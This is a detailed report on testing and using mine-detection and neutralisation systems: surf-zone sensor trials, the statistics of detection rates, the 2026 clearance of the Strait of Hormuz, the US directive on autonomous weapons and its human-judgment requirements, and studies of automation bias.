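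The laser detector did not meet the Navy's detection requirements at all the depths it was supposed to cover. DOT&E warned that if a system finds a smaller share of mines than the Navy's planning software assumes, the commander will probably underestimate the residual risk. In the earlier example, a lane had an even chance of holding one mine. If the true detection rate were 70% instead of the assumed 90%, the chance that a mine remained after a search found nothing would be about 23% instead of about 9%.

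In 2015 the neutraliser could not attack mines close to the surface, because safety interlocks protected the helicopter from the explosion. This ruled out most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios. The neutraliser also often lost its fibre-optic link, and Navy testers judged it ineffective in swift currents. These trials did not take place in the surf, where currents and cable damage would be at least as serious.

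The newer equipment may also have made detection errors. Ethan Connell, a researcher at George Mason University, told Military Times that in clear water off Southern California the systems had reported both more and fewer mines than were present. Connell did not give detection or false alarm rates, so the size of the errors is unclear.

### COBRA: a camera for the beach

COBRA (Coastal Battlefield Reconnaissance and Analysis) was the part of the package closest to the surf zone. It is a camera that records several bands of light and is carried on an uncrewed helicopter called the Fire Scout. The first version, Block I, could detect unburied mines and obstacles on a beach in daylight. According to DOT&E's *Coastal Battlefield Reconnaissance and Analysis (COBRA) System*, Block II was to add detection at night and in the surf zone, and Block III was to add detection of buried mines.

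For Block II, the U.S. Navy planned a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional image. Its range in the surf would depend on the clarity of the water. Ignoring foam and the spreading of the beam, the returning power falls as

e^(−2kz)

where z is the depth and k measures how quickly the water absorbs and scatters light. At a depth of 2 m, about 45% of the power would remain if k were 0.2 per metre, a plausible value for clear coastal water. If suspended sand raised k to 2 per metre, about 0.03% would remain. Test results from clear water would therefore reveal little about performance in sandy surf.

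Block I stored its images onboard, and operators examined them after the aircraft landed. Commanders could use the results to choose a clear route or to aim guided bombs at mines and obstacles.

The Navy canceled an assessment in 2014 when a rocket exploded after launch at Wallops Island, Virginia, and damaged both test aircraft. Sailors ran the first of five planned periods of operational testing there in May 2017. Operating from shore, they flew 21 missions over mines and obstacles on bare sand and on sand with vegetation. The test did not include underwater mines.

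The camera was reliable, but both aircraft were out of service for several days. Block I missed its requirement for one class of targets, though the public report gives no detection percentages. DOT&E considered its capability marginal but better than any existing way of scouting a beach. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) pointed out that such scouting had previously meant sending sailors or marines ashore, where they risked their lives and might reveal the landing site.

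The targets in the test were minefields, lines of mines and obstacles, which can be easier to detect than single mines. If a camera has a 0.5 probability of detecting each mine in a line of ten, and an operator needs to see three to recognise the line, the operator would detect about 95% of such lines even though the camera would miss half the mines on average. That may be enough to warn a landing force away from a beach, but not to clear a lane through it.

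The Navy declared COBRA ready for initial use on 31 July 2017, the last day of a schedule it had already extended five times, by almost ten years in all. The DoD Inspector General objected that four of the five test periods remained, that the system had not fully met a primary requirement and that the trial had not included very small mines. He concluded that the Navy had declared it ready to avoid a sixth extension.

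COBRA met the readiness definition in its own programme document, which required delivery of one system with training, spare parts and support equipment. The Inspector General applied the Pentagon's broader definition, which also required the unit to be able to carry out its missions. The Navy said early analysis of further tests suggested that it had corrected many of the faults. After meeting Navy officials, the Inspector General accepted a plan for proceeding but still wanted evidence of the corrections.

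The Navy removed COBRA Block I from the package in fiscal 2024, along with Knifefish, an uncrewed submarine meant to find buried mines. DOT&E's current list of parts includes no dedicated surf zone sensor. The Navy does not appear to have published results from an operational test of Block II in the surf.

### Designing a sound test for the surf zone

A surf zone test should begin with mines whose number and positions the operators do not know, and some lanes should contain none. Otherwise, operators may keep looking until they have found the expected total, or mark doubtful contacts because they know a mine must be nearby. An independent team should place the mines and score the results, as in the Sequim Bay trials of munitions sensors.

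In the surf, that team also has to track how the mines move and become buried. It could measure each mine's position and depth shortly before the search and again afterwards. The detection rate should cover all the mines, including any that sank too deep for the sensor.

The clutter should also be real, such as rocks, scrap and old fishing gear already on the beach, rather than a few clean objects chosen by the manufacturer, because developers may have trained their software on objects like the manufacturer's. Testers need to set the software's threshold and the scoring rules before the test. In a 2016 report, DOT&E called the Navy's results from the 2015 package trial incorrect because the Navy left out some of the data.

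DOT&E found that about half of the effectiveness problems newly discovered in operational tests in fiscal 2014 appeared only under realistic conditions. For a surf robot, these conditions include waves, ordinary crews and a second vehicle returning to each recorded position.

The same test should include jamming. The vehicle should search with working links, without satellite fixes, and without either satellite fixes or communications. In another run, testers could give it a false starting position. They should then measure whether it finds the mines, whether a second vehicle can reacquire them, and whether testers can identify any strip it failed to search from its log. A jamming test that checks only whether the vehicle survives and returns would not measure any of this.

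The number of mines limits what even a well-run test can establish. If a system misses each mine independently with probability q, the chance that it finds all n mines is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a test with 30 mines, q is 9.5%. A system with that miss rate would have a 63% chance of missing at least one of the ten mines in the illustrative lane. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

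| Test mines, all found | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Resulting chance of missing at least one of ten mines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 5% |

The last row matches the 99.5% clearance goal that US doctrine gives as an example, but it covers only detection. To rule out a miss rate above 10%, testers need 29 mines if the system finds them all, 46 if it misses one and 61 if it misses two.

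Small tests are much better at exposing a poor system than at confirming a good one, so a small trial can justify stopping a programme but not relying on its system in a landing. If a system missed 10 of 30 mines, for example, testers could reject a claim of 90% detection, because a system with that detection rate would miss at least 10 in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

Repeated passes over the same mines add less information than the same number of separate mines. If m is the number of passes over each mine and ρ is the correlation between their results, the number of independent trials is roughly

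n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the total number of passes. Ten passes over each of three mines give 30 results. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about five or six independent trials. The waves may also affect every result on a given day, so a test needs several days and preferably more than one beach.

Comparing conditions takes even more mines. At the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly 200 independent trials with the satellite signal jammed and 200 without jamming to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80%. Searching the same lanes with and without jamming can reduce that number, as long as the mines have not moved and the operators have not learned where they are.

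Measuring the false alarm rate also requires searching a large enough area. If a search of the illustrative lane produced no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would still be 60 per square kilometre, or an average of three per lane. Searching 20 such lanes without a false alarm would lower that limit to three per square kilometre.

Each result applies only to the software and sensors that were tested. The Navy's suppliers say they can retrain a recognition model in six days, but a full test requires laying and recovering hundreds of mines in the surf, and nobody could do that so often. Developers could instead check each update against recordings from the full test, then try it on a smaller set of newly placed mines. A larger change, such as a new sonar, would need another full test.

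## Clearing the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the 2026 war. The US military began clearing Iranian mines from it in April and declared the main shipping lanes clear in August. In early December Iran was still reporting that tankers had hit mines, but no maritime authority appears to have confirmed any of them.

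The strait is deep enough for loaded supertankers, which need about 20 m of water, so it is far deeper than the surf zone. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs US forces in the Middle East, does not appear to have published how many mines its forces found, how deep they searched, or which positioning methods and communications links they used. The operation is therefore poor evidence about detection rates. It is more useful for understanding how people confirm what a sensor has marked and why others may doubt a claim of clearance.

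### From the first search to a claim of clearance

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Accounts differ on when the mining started. Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*, a Reuters article from April, cited March reports of about a dozen mines, while Slayton's *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (2026) dated the first mines to early April. On 11 April two US destroyers passed through the strait to begin establishing a safe route. Underwater drones were to follow within days, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

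An uncrewed boat towed the AQS-20, the sonar from the Navy's mine countermeasures package, back and forth in strips 100 feet (30 m) wide, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Western Journal's *Navy Sends Robots to Take Out Iranian Mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Battery-powered underwater vehicles also searched. Retired vice admiral Kevin Donegan said in Fox News' *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz* that such vehicles map the seabed in a grid and use high-resolution sonar to tell possible mines from debris.

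A rough calculation shows why this takes weeks. Each of the two main lanes is about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) wide, so a boat would need about 122 passes to cover one. If the lane were 20 nautical miles long and the boat towed its sonar at 5 knots, the search would take 20 days without a break, but real boats need many breaks. According to a Navy briefing described in Hunterbrook's *Demining Hormuz*, each mission required more than four hours of maintenance beforehand, plus 1.5 hours of work on GPS and sonar.

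US forces concentrated first on a southern route near the Omani coast. In June the Joint Maritime Information Center, an office directed by the US Navy that warns merchant ships of danger, called that route clear of mines. But it also gave the position of a confirmed mine near the route and told ships to stay out of the main lanes, according to The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*.

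Iran had promised in a June agreement to remove the mines in the main lanes, but the agreement collapsed and Iran never removed them. On 25 August President Donald Trump announced that all mines in the strait's international waters were gone. In Axios' *Trump* (2026), two unnamed US officials confirmed this only for the main lanes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made the same narrower claim in a video two days later. The transcript in Grabien's *Adm. Brad Cooper Announces that the U.S. Forces Have Cleared an International* does not include the number of mines cleared.

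### Divers, contractors and remote craft

Official and anonymous accounts differ on who removed the mines. Cooper credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft. The officials who spoke to Axios said that underwater drones had located more than 100 suspected mines and that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate them. Both accounts could be true if the military divided the work, but CENTCOM does not appear to have said whether that happened.

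Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026) relays a longer account from the Financial Times, based on people familiar with the mission. According to that account, small teams of divers worked mostly at night for four months. They travelled in rubber boats and used robotic boats and underwater vehicles with towed sonar to locate mines.

Three ships that the Navy normally uses for mine countermeasures in the Gulf had been elsewhere since at least early June, according to hromadske's *US Navy carried out secret four-month mine-clearing operation in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which drew on the same story. The operation therefore cannot show whether the ship-based package works, a question the Pentagon's test office had been unable to answer.

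Outside experts described the last step. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain, said a diver would approach the mine, attach a charge and destroy it. Robotic craft carrying explosives could also do this. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named the British SeaFox and the American Archerfish as suitable. Archerfish is about 2 m long and sends video through a cable to its operator, who can look at the object before destroying it.

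In both methods, people assess a sonar contact before anything is blown up. Deccan Herald reported that crews outside a minefield typically receive the search data, identify the object and choose how to neutralise it. Mark Bock, a vice president at Thales' US naval business, said that no group of uncrewed systems could yet search for, identify and destroy mines in a single process. The Navy's prize challenge, which opened the following month, addressed parts of that process.

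Britain also prepared to use remote craft. In *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*, Schuler (2026) described Royal Navy divers training on a VideoRay vehicle that clamps a charge to a mine so that its crew can detonate the charge from a distance. The divers were preparing for a planned British and French mission, so their training is not evidence of how US forces cleared the lanes.

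### Conflicting evidence about the mines

The best-known estimate comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which said on 26 June that the main lanes contained about 80 mines (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes*). *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (Chatham House, 2026) reported the same day that there were four suspected minefields around the lanes, none of them confirmed.

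The US Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, was certain that there were mines in the strait but would not say how many. "There's no chance they're not there," he said in an interview quoted in *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says* (Schuler, 2026). He thought Iran mainly wanted to force ships into lanes near its own shore.

Much less physical evidence was available to the public. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that the Financial Times cited only one confirmed mine sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Wittels and colleagues had dated a Pakistani report of a mine near Oman to mid-June. The two accounts may refer to the same mine. Analysts also told the Financial Times that satellite images did not clearly support some of Iran's claims.

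There could have been more than one mine despite the single public sighting, since Caudle based his answer on classified intelligence. The drones counted more than 100 suspected objects, but these could have included 80 mines or only a dozen, with the rest scrap, so the count does not confirm the IMO estimate. Checking the estimate would require CENTCOM to publish how many of the objects people identified as mines.

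Allied governments privately doubted the August claim. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) reports that people familiar with the allied assessments believed the clearance had made progress but had not removed all of an estimated 80 to 150 mines. An unnamed person familiar with the US position called those figures outdated. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said only Iran knew where the mines were.

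The table sets out the main statements from 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Type of statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | IMO | Official estimate | About 80 mines in the main lanes |
| 7 July | Admiral Caudle | Official | Mines are present; number classified |
| 25 August | Two US officials | Anonymous | More than 100 suspected mines located; main lanes now clear |
| 25 August | Joint Maritime Information Center | Official | Continuing risk of drifting or uncharted mines |
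| 26 August | Kazem Gharibabadi | Official | Only Iran knows the mines' locations |
| 27 August | Admiral Cooper | Official | Main lanes clear; no count |
| 28 August | People familiar with allied assessments | Anonymous | Some of 80 to 150 mines probably remain |

Some of these claims are compatible because they cover different areas. The marked lanes could be clear while mines remain outside them or drift in later. Shipowners and their security advisers told the Financial Times that they believed the southern part of the strait was clear but were less sure of the rest.

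### The tanker of 31 August

Four days after Cooper's video, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that a "rogue supertanker" on the southern route had hit two mines, caught fire and stopped, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says oil tanker caught fire near Hormuz after hitting mines* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *CENTCOM Says Iran Attempts to Intimidate Shipping with False Reports* reported that the Guards gave no details about the ship. Ajel News' *US Central Command denies tanker hit mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported CENTCOM's reply that no ship had hit a mine in the strait.

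Both statements were official, and both sides had reasons to make them. Iran wanted ships to use its route, while the United States wanted them to trust the one it protected. The ship's name and pictures of its hull below the waterline would help settle the dispute, but neither side appears to have published them.

Iran's claims became more frequent in November. Stickings and Watkins (2026) reported in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* that naval experts doubted them. IBTimes Australia reported in *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* that the Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers struck between early November and 1 December but knew of no authority that had confirmed a mine strike. Experts thought Iranian attacks were a more likely cause of the explosions, according to 24ur's *Na treh tankerjih v Hormuški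 ožini odjeknile eksplozije*.

The cause of damage to a ship matters because a drone or missile attack is not evidence that a mine search failed. On 2 December, Iran's navy said that a tanker had hit a mine after entering a prohibited area with its identification and navigation systems off (Reuters, *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine*, 2026). Two days later, the Revolutionary Guards said that three more tankers had hit mines since the previous night (Reuters, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines*, 2026). No independent confirmation of either claim appears to be public.

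### Satellite interference in the Gulf

GPS jamming was widespread in the Gulf in 2026. Chatham House attributed it to missile defences and noted that it disrupted the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Maritime guidance relayed by PortNews (2026) warned of continuing interference with satellite navigation. Neither account identifies a specific case of spoofing. Many ships had switched off their broadcasts to avoid attack, so a ship's absence from a tracking map does not prove jamming.

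There appears to be no public evidence that satellite interference helped or hindered the mine hunters. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because a navy would have good reason to keep any such weakness secret.

The uncrewed boat's search depended on accurate positions. If its position shifted by 20 m between two neighbouring strips, it could leave a gap two thirds as wide as a strip. Divers returning at night would also have had to search a larger area for each contact. But they would have been less likely than a crawler in the surf to find the wrong object. Across two lanes of the size assumed earlier, 100 randomly scattered contacts would typically lie several hundred metres apart, whereas clutter in the illustrative surf lane is only metres apart.

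### What a clean search establishes

Iran could make a route seem dangerous simply by announcing that it had mined it. US forces then had to check whether this was true, Donegan said, which took time. Even a search that finds nothing cannot prove that a route is safe. If p is the chance beforehand that the route is mined, and d is the chance that the search would find something if it were, the chance that the route is mined after a clean search is

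p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and d is 90%, this gives 9%, the same as for the surf lane with an even chance of holding one mine. Of 1,000 such routes, 500 would have no mines and the search would miss the mines on another 50, so 50 of the 550 clean searches would be wrong. The table shows how much the result changes with p and d.

| Chance of mines before the search | Search would find them 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
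|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 47% |

If there is strong intelligence that a route is mined, one search that finds no mines can do little to settle whether mines are there, even with good equipment. This may help explain why allied governments and CENTCOM reached different conclusions. They may have started with different estimates of the number of mines, or trusted the search to different degrees.

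A search that finds no mines is stronger evidence against a large minefield than against a single mine. If a sonar has an independent 50% chance of detecting each mine, it will find at least one of ten mines 99.9% of the time, but a lone mine only half the time. Misses are not independent, however, if the mines share a feature that defeats the sonar. Chatham House said that most of the mines were Maham 3 and Maham 7 types, which deflect sonar and are extremely hard to detect.

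The search found suspected mines in the main lanes, but it may not have found them all. If there were 80 mines and the clearance met the 99.5% goal in US doctrine, the chance that at least one remained would still be about 33%. With 150 mines, it would be 53%. Even a clearance that met this goal therefore could not establish Cooper's claim that the lanes were free of mines. Ships may accept some risk, however. A naval analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the Navy need not remove every mine, and that some areas have remained uncleared since the world wars.

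*Demining operations chart course for Strait of Hormuz opening* (Harding, 2026) reports that in early May experts inferred that US forces had probably cleared a route, because at least two US-registered ships had come through safely. Two safe passages are weak evidence that a route is clear. If each ship had a 10% chance of setting off a mine on a mined route, both passing safely would lower the probability that the route was mined only from 50% to 45%.

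By the end of November, CENTCOM had counted more than 4,000 commercial ships that crossed the strait under US protection. If none hit a mine and all faced the same independent risk, the 95% upper confidence limit on that risk is about 1 in 1,300 per passage. But these passages tested only the tracks the ships followed, and some influence mines let several ships pass before they fire.

The count is also hard to check. CENTCOM's totals for late October and late November imply about 30 protected passages a day, while a public tracker recorded only 5.4 a day in the last week of November. Ships that had turned off their position broadcasts probably account for most of the difference.

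### Mining the route again

A search result describes a route only at the time of the search. On 30 August, within days of the clearance announcement, US forces struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the strait. Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran trade attacks on ships as fighting flares up again* (2026) attributed the first US strikes on Iran in a month to the threat of new mines.

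Cooper told Congress in May that US strikes had destroyed more than 90% of Iran's roughly 8,000 mines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Iran could therefore still have up to about 800, ten times as many as the IMO estimated were in the main lanes. Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, told Harding that Iran could mine the Omani side again within a few days if its crews were not under fire.

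CENTCOM responded by patrolling. In late October, Cooper said that the main routes remained clear and that US forces were watching them, according to Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*. The Revolutionary Guards demanded proof of the clearance, according to Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat on 29 November. CENTCOM said the boat had been trying to lay mines and repeated that the main routes were clear.

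The strike is evidence that US surveillance can catch a minelayer. It does not reveal how many others got through.

Even a small chance of unnoticed mining each day adds up. If p₀ is the chance that the route is mined just after a clean search and r is the daily chance that someone mines it unnoticed, the chance after t days is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − r)^t

With the 9% from the earlier example and an assumed r of 1%, the chance rises to about 33% after 30 days and is back to its pre-search level of 50% after 60. If better surveillance reduced r to 0.1%, the chance would be only about 18% after 100 days, roughly the time between Cooper's August video and early December. Keeping a route clear therefore requires both surveillance and repeated searches.

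### From the strait to the surf

A human is still needed to confirm suspected mines in the surf zone, but the methods used in the strait may not work there. A diver in the strait could approach a suspected mine and attach a charge by hand. Waves and cloudy water would make this much harder in the surf, and if the mine is buried, an operator may have to judge from a metal detector's signal alone.

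Most of the operation's sonar methods do not work in the surf zone, because a boat cannot tow sonar through breaking waves as it can through water tens of metres deep. Success at Hormuz would therefore not prove that the same equipment could search a beach.

The teams in the strait also had far more time. They had about four months and could return to doubtful contacts on another night, while the Marine Corps requirement of 2001 allowed at most 90 minutes. A surf-zone minefield could also be much denser, with about two mines per metre of shore in the National Research Council's nominal defence.

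Commanders, like shipowners, would find it hard to decide whether to trust a claim of clearance. To judge it, they need the boundaries of the searched area, the time of the search, the number of unidentified contacts and the detection rate against similar mines in similar water. CENTCOM gave the boundaries but none of the rest. Shipowners could wait and watch other vessels cross first, but the crews of the first landing craft would have no earlier crossings to learn from.

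An enemy could also mine a beach lane again after the search, perhaps with rockets like those on Larak Island. The last search should therefore happen as shortly before the landing as possible, and someone should watch the lane until the first craft has crossed.

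## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the decisions left to people

In the methods experts described for the Strait of Hormuz, a person assessed each suspected mine before destroying it. US policy does not always require this. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a machine may choose and attack targets by itself if senior officials have approved it and its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover unarmed robots, so it does not protect against the most dangerous error in a beach search, which is an unarmed detector's failure to mark a mine.

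### The current text and its overdue revision

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, called the new version the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

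The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public as of early December.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for controllable systems, which it defines as those that can be monitored and corrected as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a submerged vehicle that has lost its communications link. If the new directive applied that definition strictly, it could rule out armed vehicles that work alone under water, while a looser definition could make them easier to field.

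Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger US troops and allies. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Congress may also write the phrase about human judgment into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a draft defence bill that would do so. The House passed its own version in July, but the full Senate had not taken up either version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both versions lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass a final bill.

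### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some of these systems are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

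The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to more familiar terms. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons have a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons have a human "out of the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find possible targets, rank them and steer the weapon on its final approach, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator can also select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla of ships, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank.

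Under this distinction, an operator who approves nine mapped contacts in the illustrative lane has probably selected a specific group, so a vehicle could destroy those nine after losing its link and still count as semi-autonomous. If the operator instead approves every mine in the lane, wherever the vehicle may find it, the operator has probably named only a type of target, and the vehicle would count as autonomous.

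### Judgment, testing and review

According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement for human judgment refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each explosion. The appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. A commander who sends an autonomous vehicle into a closed lane for one hour might meet the requirement without seeing any sonar images.

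Developers must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. For a mine-destroying robot, that should include surf, decoys and jamming. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will.

The directive sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum number of wrong engagements. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It focuses mainly on unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Blowing up a rock would probably count as one, but driving past a mine would not, because the machine has used no force. Although a missed mine fits the directive's broad definition of a failure, the department defines minimising failures as reducing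 unintended engagements to an acceptable level.

Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply. The law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

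Little of this is public. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so it is unclear whether any vehicle that destroys mines has been reviewed.

Retraining could make the review difficult to apply. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ enough to fall outside the original approval, but the directive does not specify how large the difference must be. The six-day retraining that the Navy's suppliers advertise would be of little use if every new seabed required three senior signatures, but without any new review a vehicle could destroy objects on a seabed where nobody had tested it.

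Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment and data. An audit published in October 2026 suggests that programmes may neglect this. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The audit concerned separate guidelines from 2021. Some of the projects were in early stages, and not all were weapons.

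### Lost communications

The original Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it would not attack any target that an operator had not already selected.

The 2023 directive no longer has a separate clause on degraded or lost communications. The change may make little difference for semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition engage only targets an operator has selected. For all weapons, the directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

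An autonomous vehicle may therefore keep destroying mines after its link fails, provided that it stays within those limits. It needs an accurate position to stay in the approved lane. With a position error of 20 m, it could leave the lane and destroy something outside it while its recorded position was still inside. A time limit is more dependable, because a clock works under water and jamming does not affect it.

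Whether a weapon counts as operator-supervised also depends on its design, not on whether its communications link is working. A vehicle designed to let a person intervene apparently stays in that category when communications fail, although nobody can then supervise it.

### Three machines under the directive

The table classifies three machines under the directive's 2023 text. These classifications are interpretations, since the Pentagon does not appear to have published a ruling on any of the machines.

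| Machine | Probable status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed detector, such as a crawler with sonar | Outside the directive | No |
| Neutraliser that a person steers and fires through a cable | Outside the directive if manually guided; otherwise semi-autonomous | No |
| Vehicle that finds and destroys mines by itself | Autonomous weapon system | Yes, twice |

The detector most clearly falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms even when they are fully autonomous. The directive would not apply if the Marine Corps sent a crawler to search a beach without any communications link. It is less clear whether it would apply if the crawler passed its contacts directly to an armed vehicle. The directive lists finding targets and presenting them to an operator among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so the two vehicles might together form one weapon system.

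Whether the directive covers the neutraliser depends on who steers it. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, for example through a wire. A vehicle such as Archerfish, which sends video through a cable to its operator, may fit that exclusion if the operator steers it all the way. If software takes over for the final approach, the vehicle is probably semi-autonomous, and the testing rules apply.

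A neutraliser that travels alone to an approved position resembles a "fire and forget" missile, which the directive also treats as semi-autonomous. Such weapons rely on procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. That is difficult in the surf. At the illustrative lane's clutter density, there is only a 46% chance that no clutter lies within 5 m of a mine.

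A vehicle that finds and destroys mines by itself fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects. Destroying mines is hard to describe as self-defence when the vehicle was sent to clear a lane, though a programme office might argue that the vehicle is defending itself when it destroys a mine in its path.

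The directive also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance. The purpose is probably to exempt the munitions themselves, since an influence mine could otherwise count as a machine that selects its own targets. But the text does not explain the exclusion, and someone could read it as also covering the equipment that destroys mines. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define a weapon system, which leaves room to argue that a clearance charge is a demolition tool rather than a weapon. Under either interpretation, a robot could decide what to blow up without any senior review. It is safer to treat the robot as an autonomous weapon, because the explosion is just as dangerous to a diver however the charge is classified.

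It is also unclear how the directive applies to a machine that can work with or without human approval, such as Vatn's SIGURD. The directive requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but not for weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons able to act alone are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how forces use them. Such restrictions are easier to change under pressure than a physical lock.

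### The UN decision of November 2026

International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, but the US government does not support one.

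In November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The convention's expert group had already been working on elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that left open whether the agreement would be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

Whether the rules cover robots that destroy mines will depend on the definitions, and countries have not yet agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Negotiators could reasonably treat a machine that attacks only objects more leniently than one that attacks people, but they would still have to address the danger to swimmers and fishing boats near the explosion.

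### How well people supervise machines

The directive assumes that trained operators can make informed decisions. Experiments on other tasks give reasons for caution. For sonar the evidence is thinner.

Breast screening is a close comparison because its readers also search grainy images for rare targets that software may have marked. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues, 2004) compared about 20 readers who used recognition software with a similar number who did not. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers with the software made the right decision about 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. Readers with the software seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there.

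If sonar operators behaved the same way and could see all the raw images, an operator who found 46% of the mines the software left unmarked would reduce the chance of missing at least one mine in the illustrative lane from 65% to about 43%. An operator who found 21% would reduce it only to about 56%. Operators might preserve more of the benefit by reading the images before seeing the software's marks, but this takes longer.

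People also follow wrong advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for those whose aid failed to announce the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it. Trained mine hunters might do better than students, but they would usually have no reliable second instrument to check the aid against.

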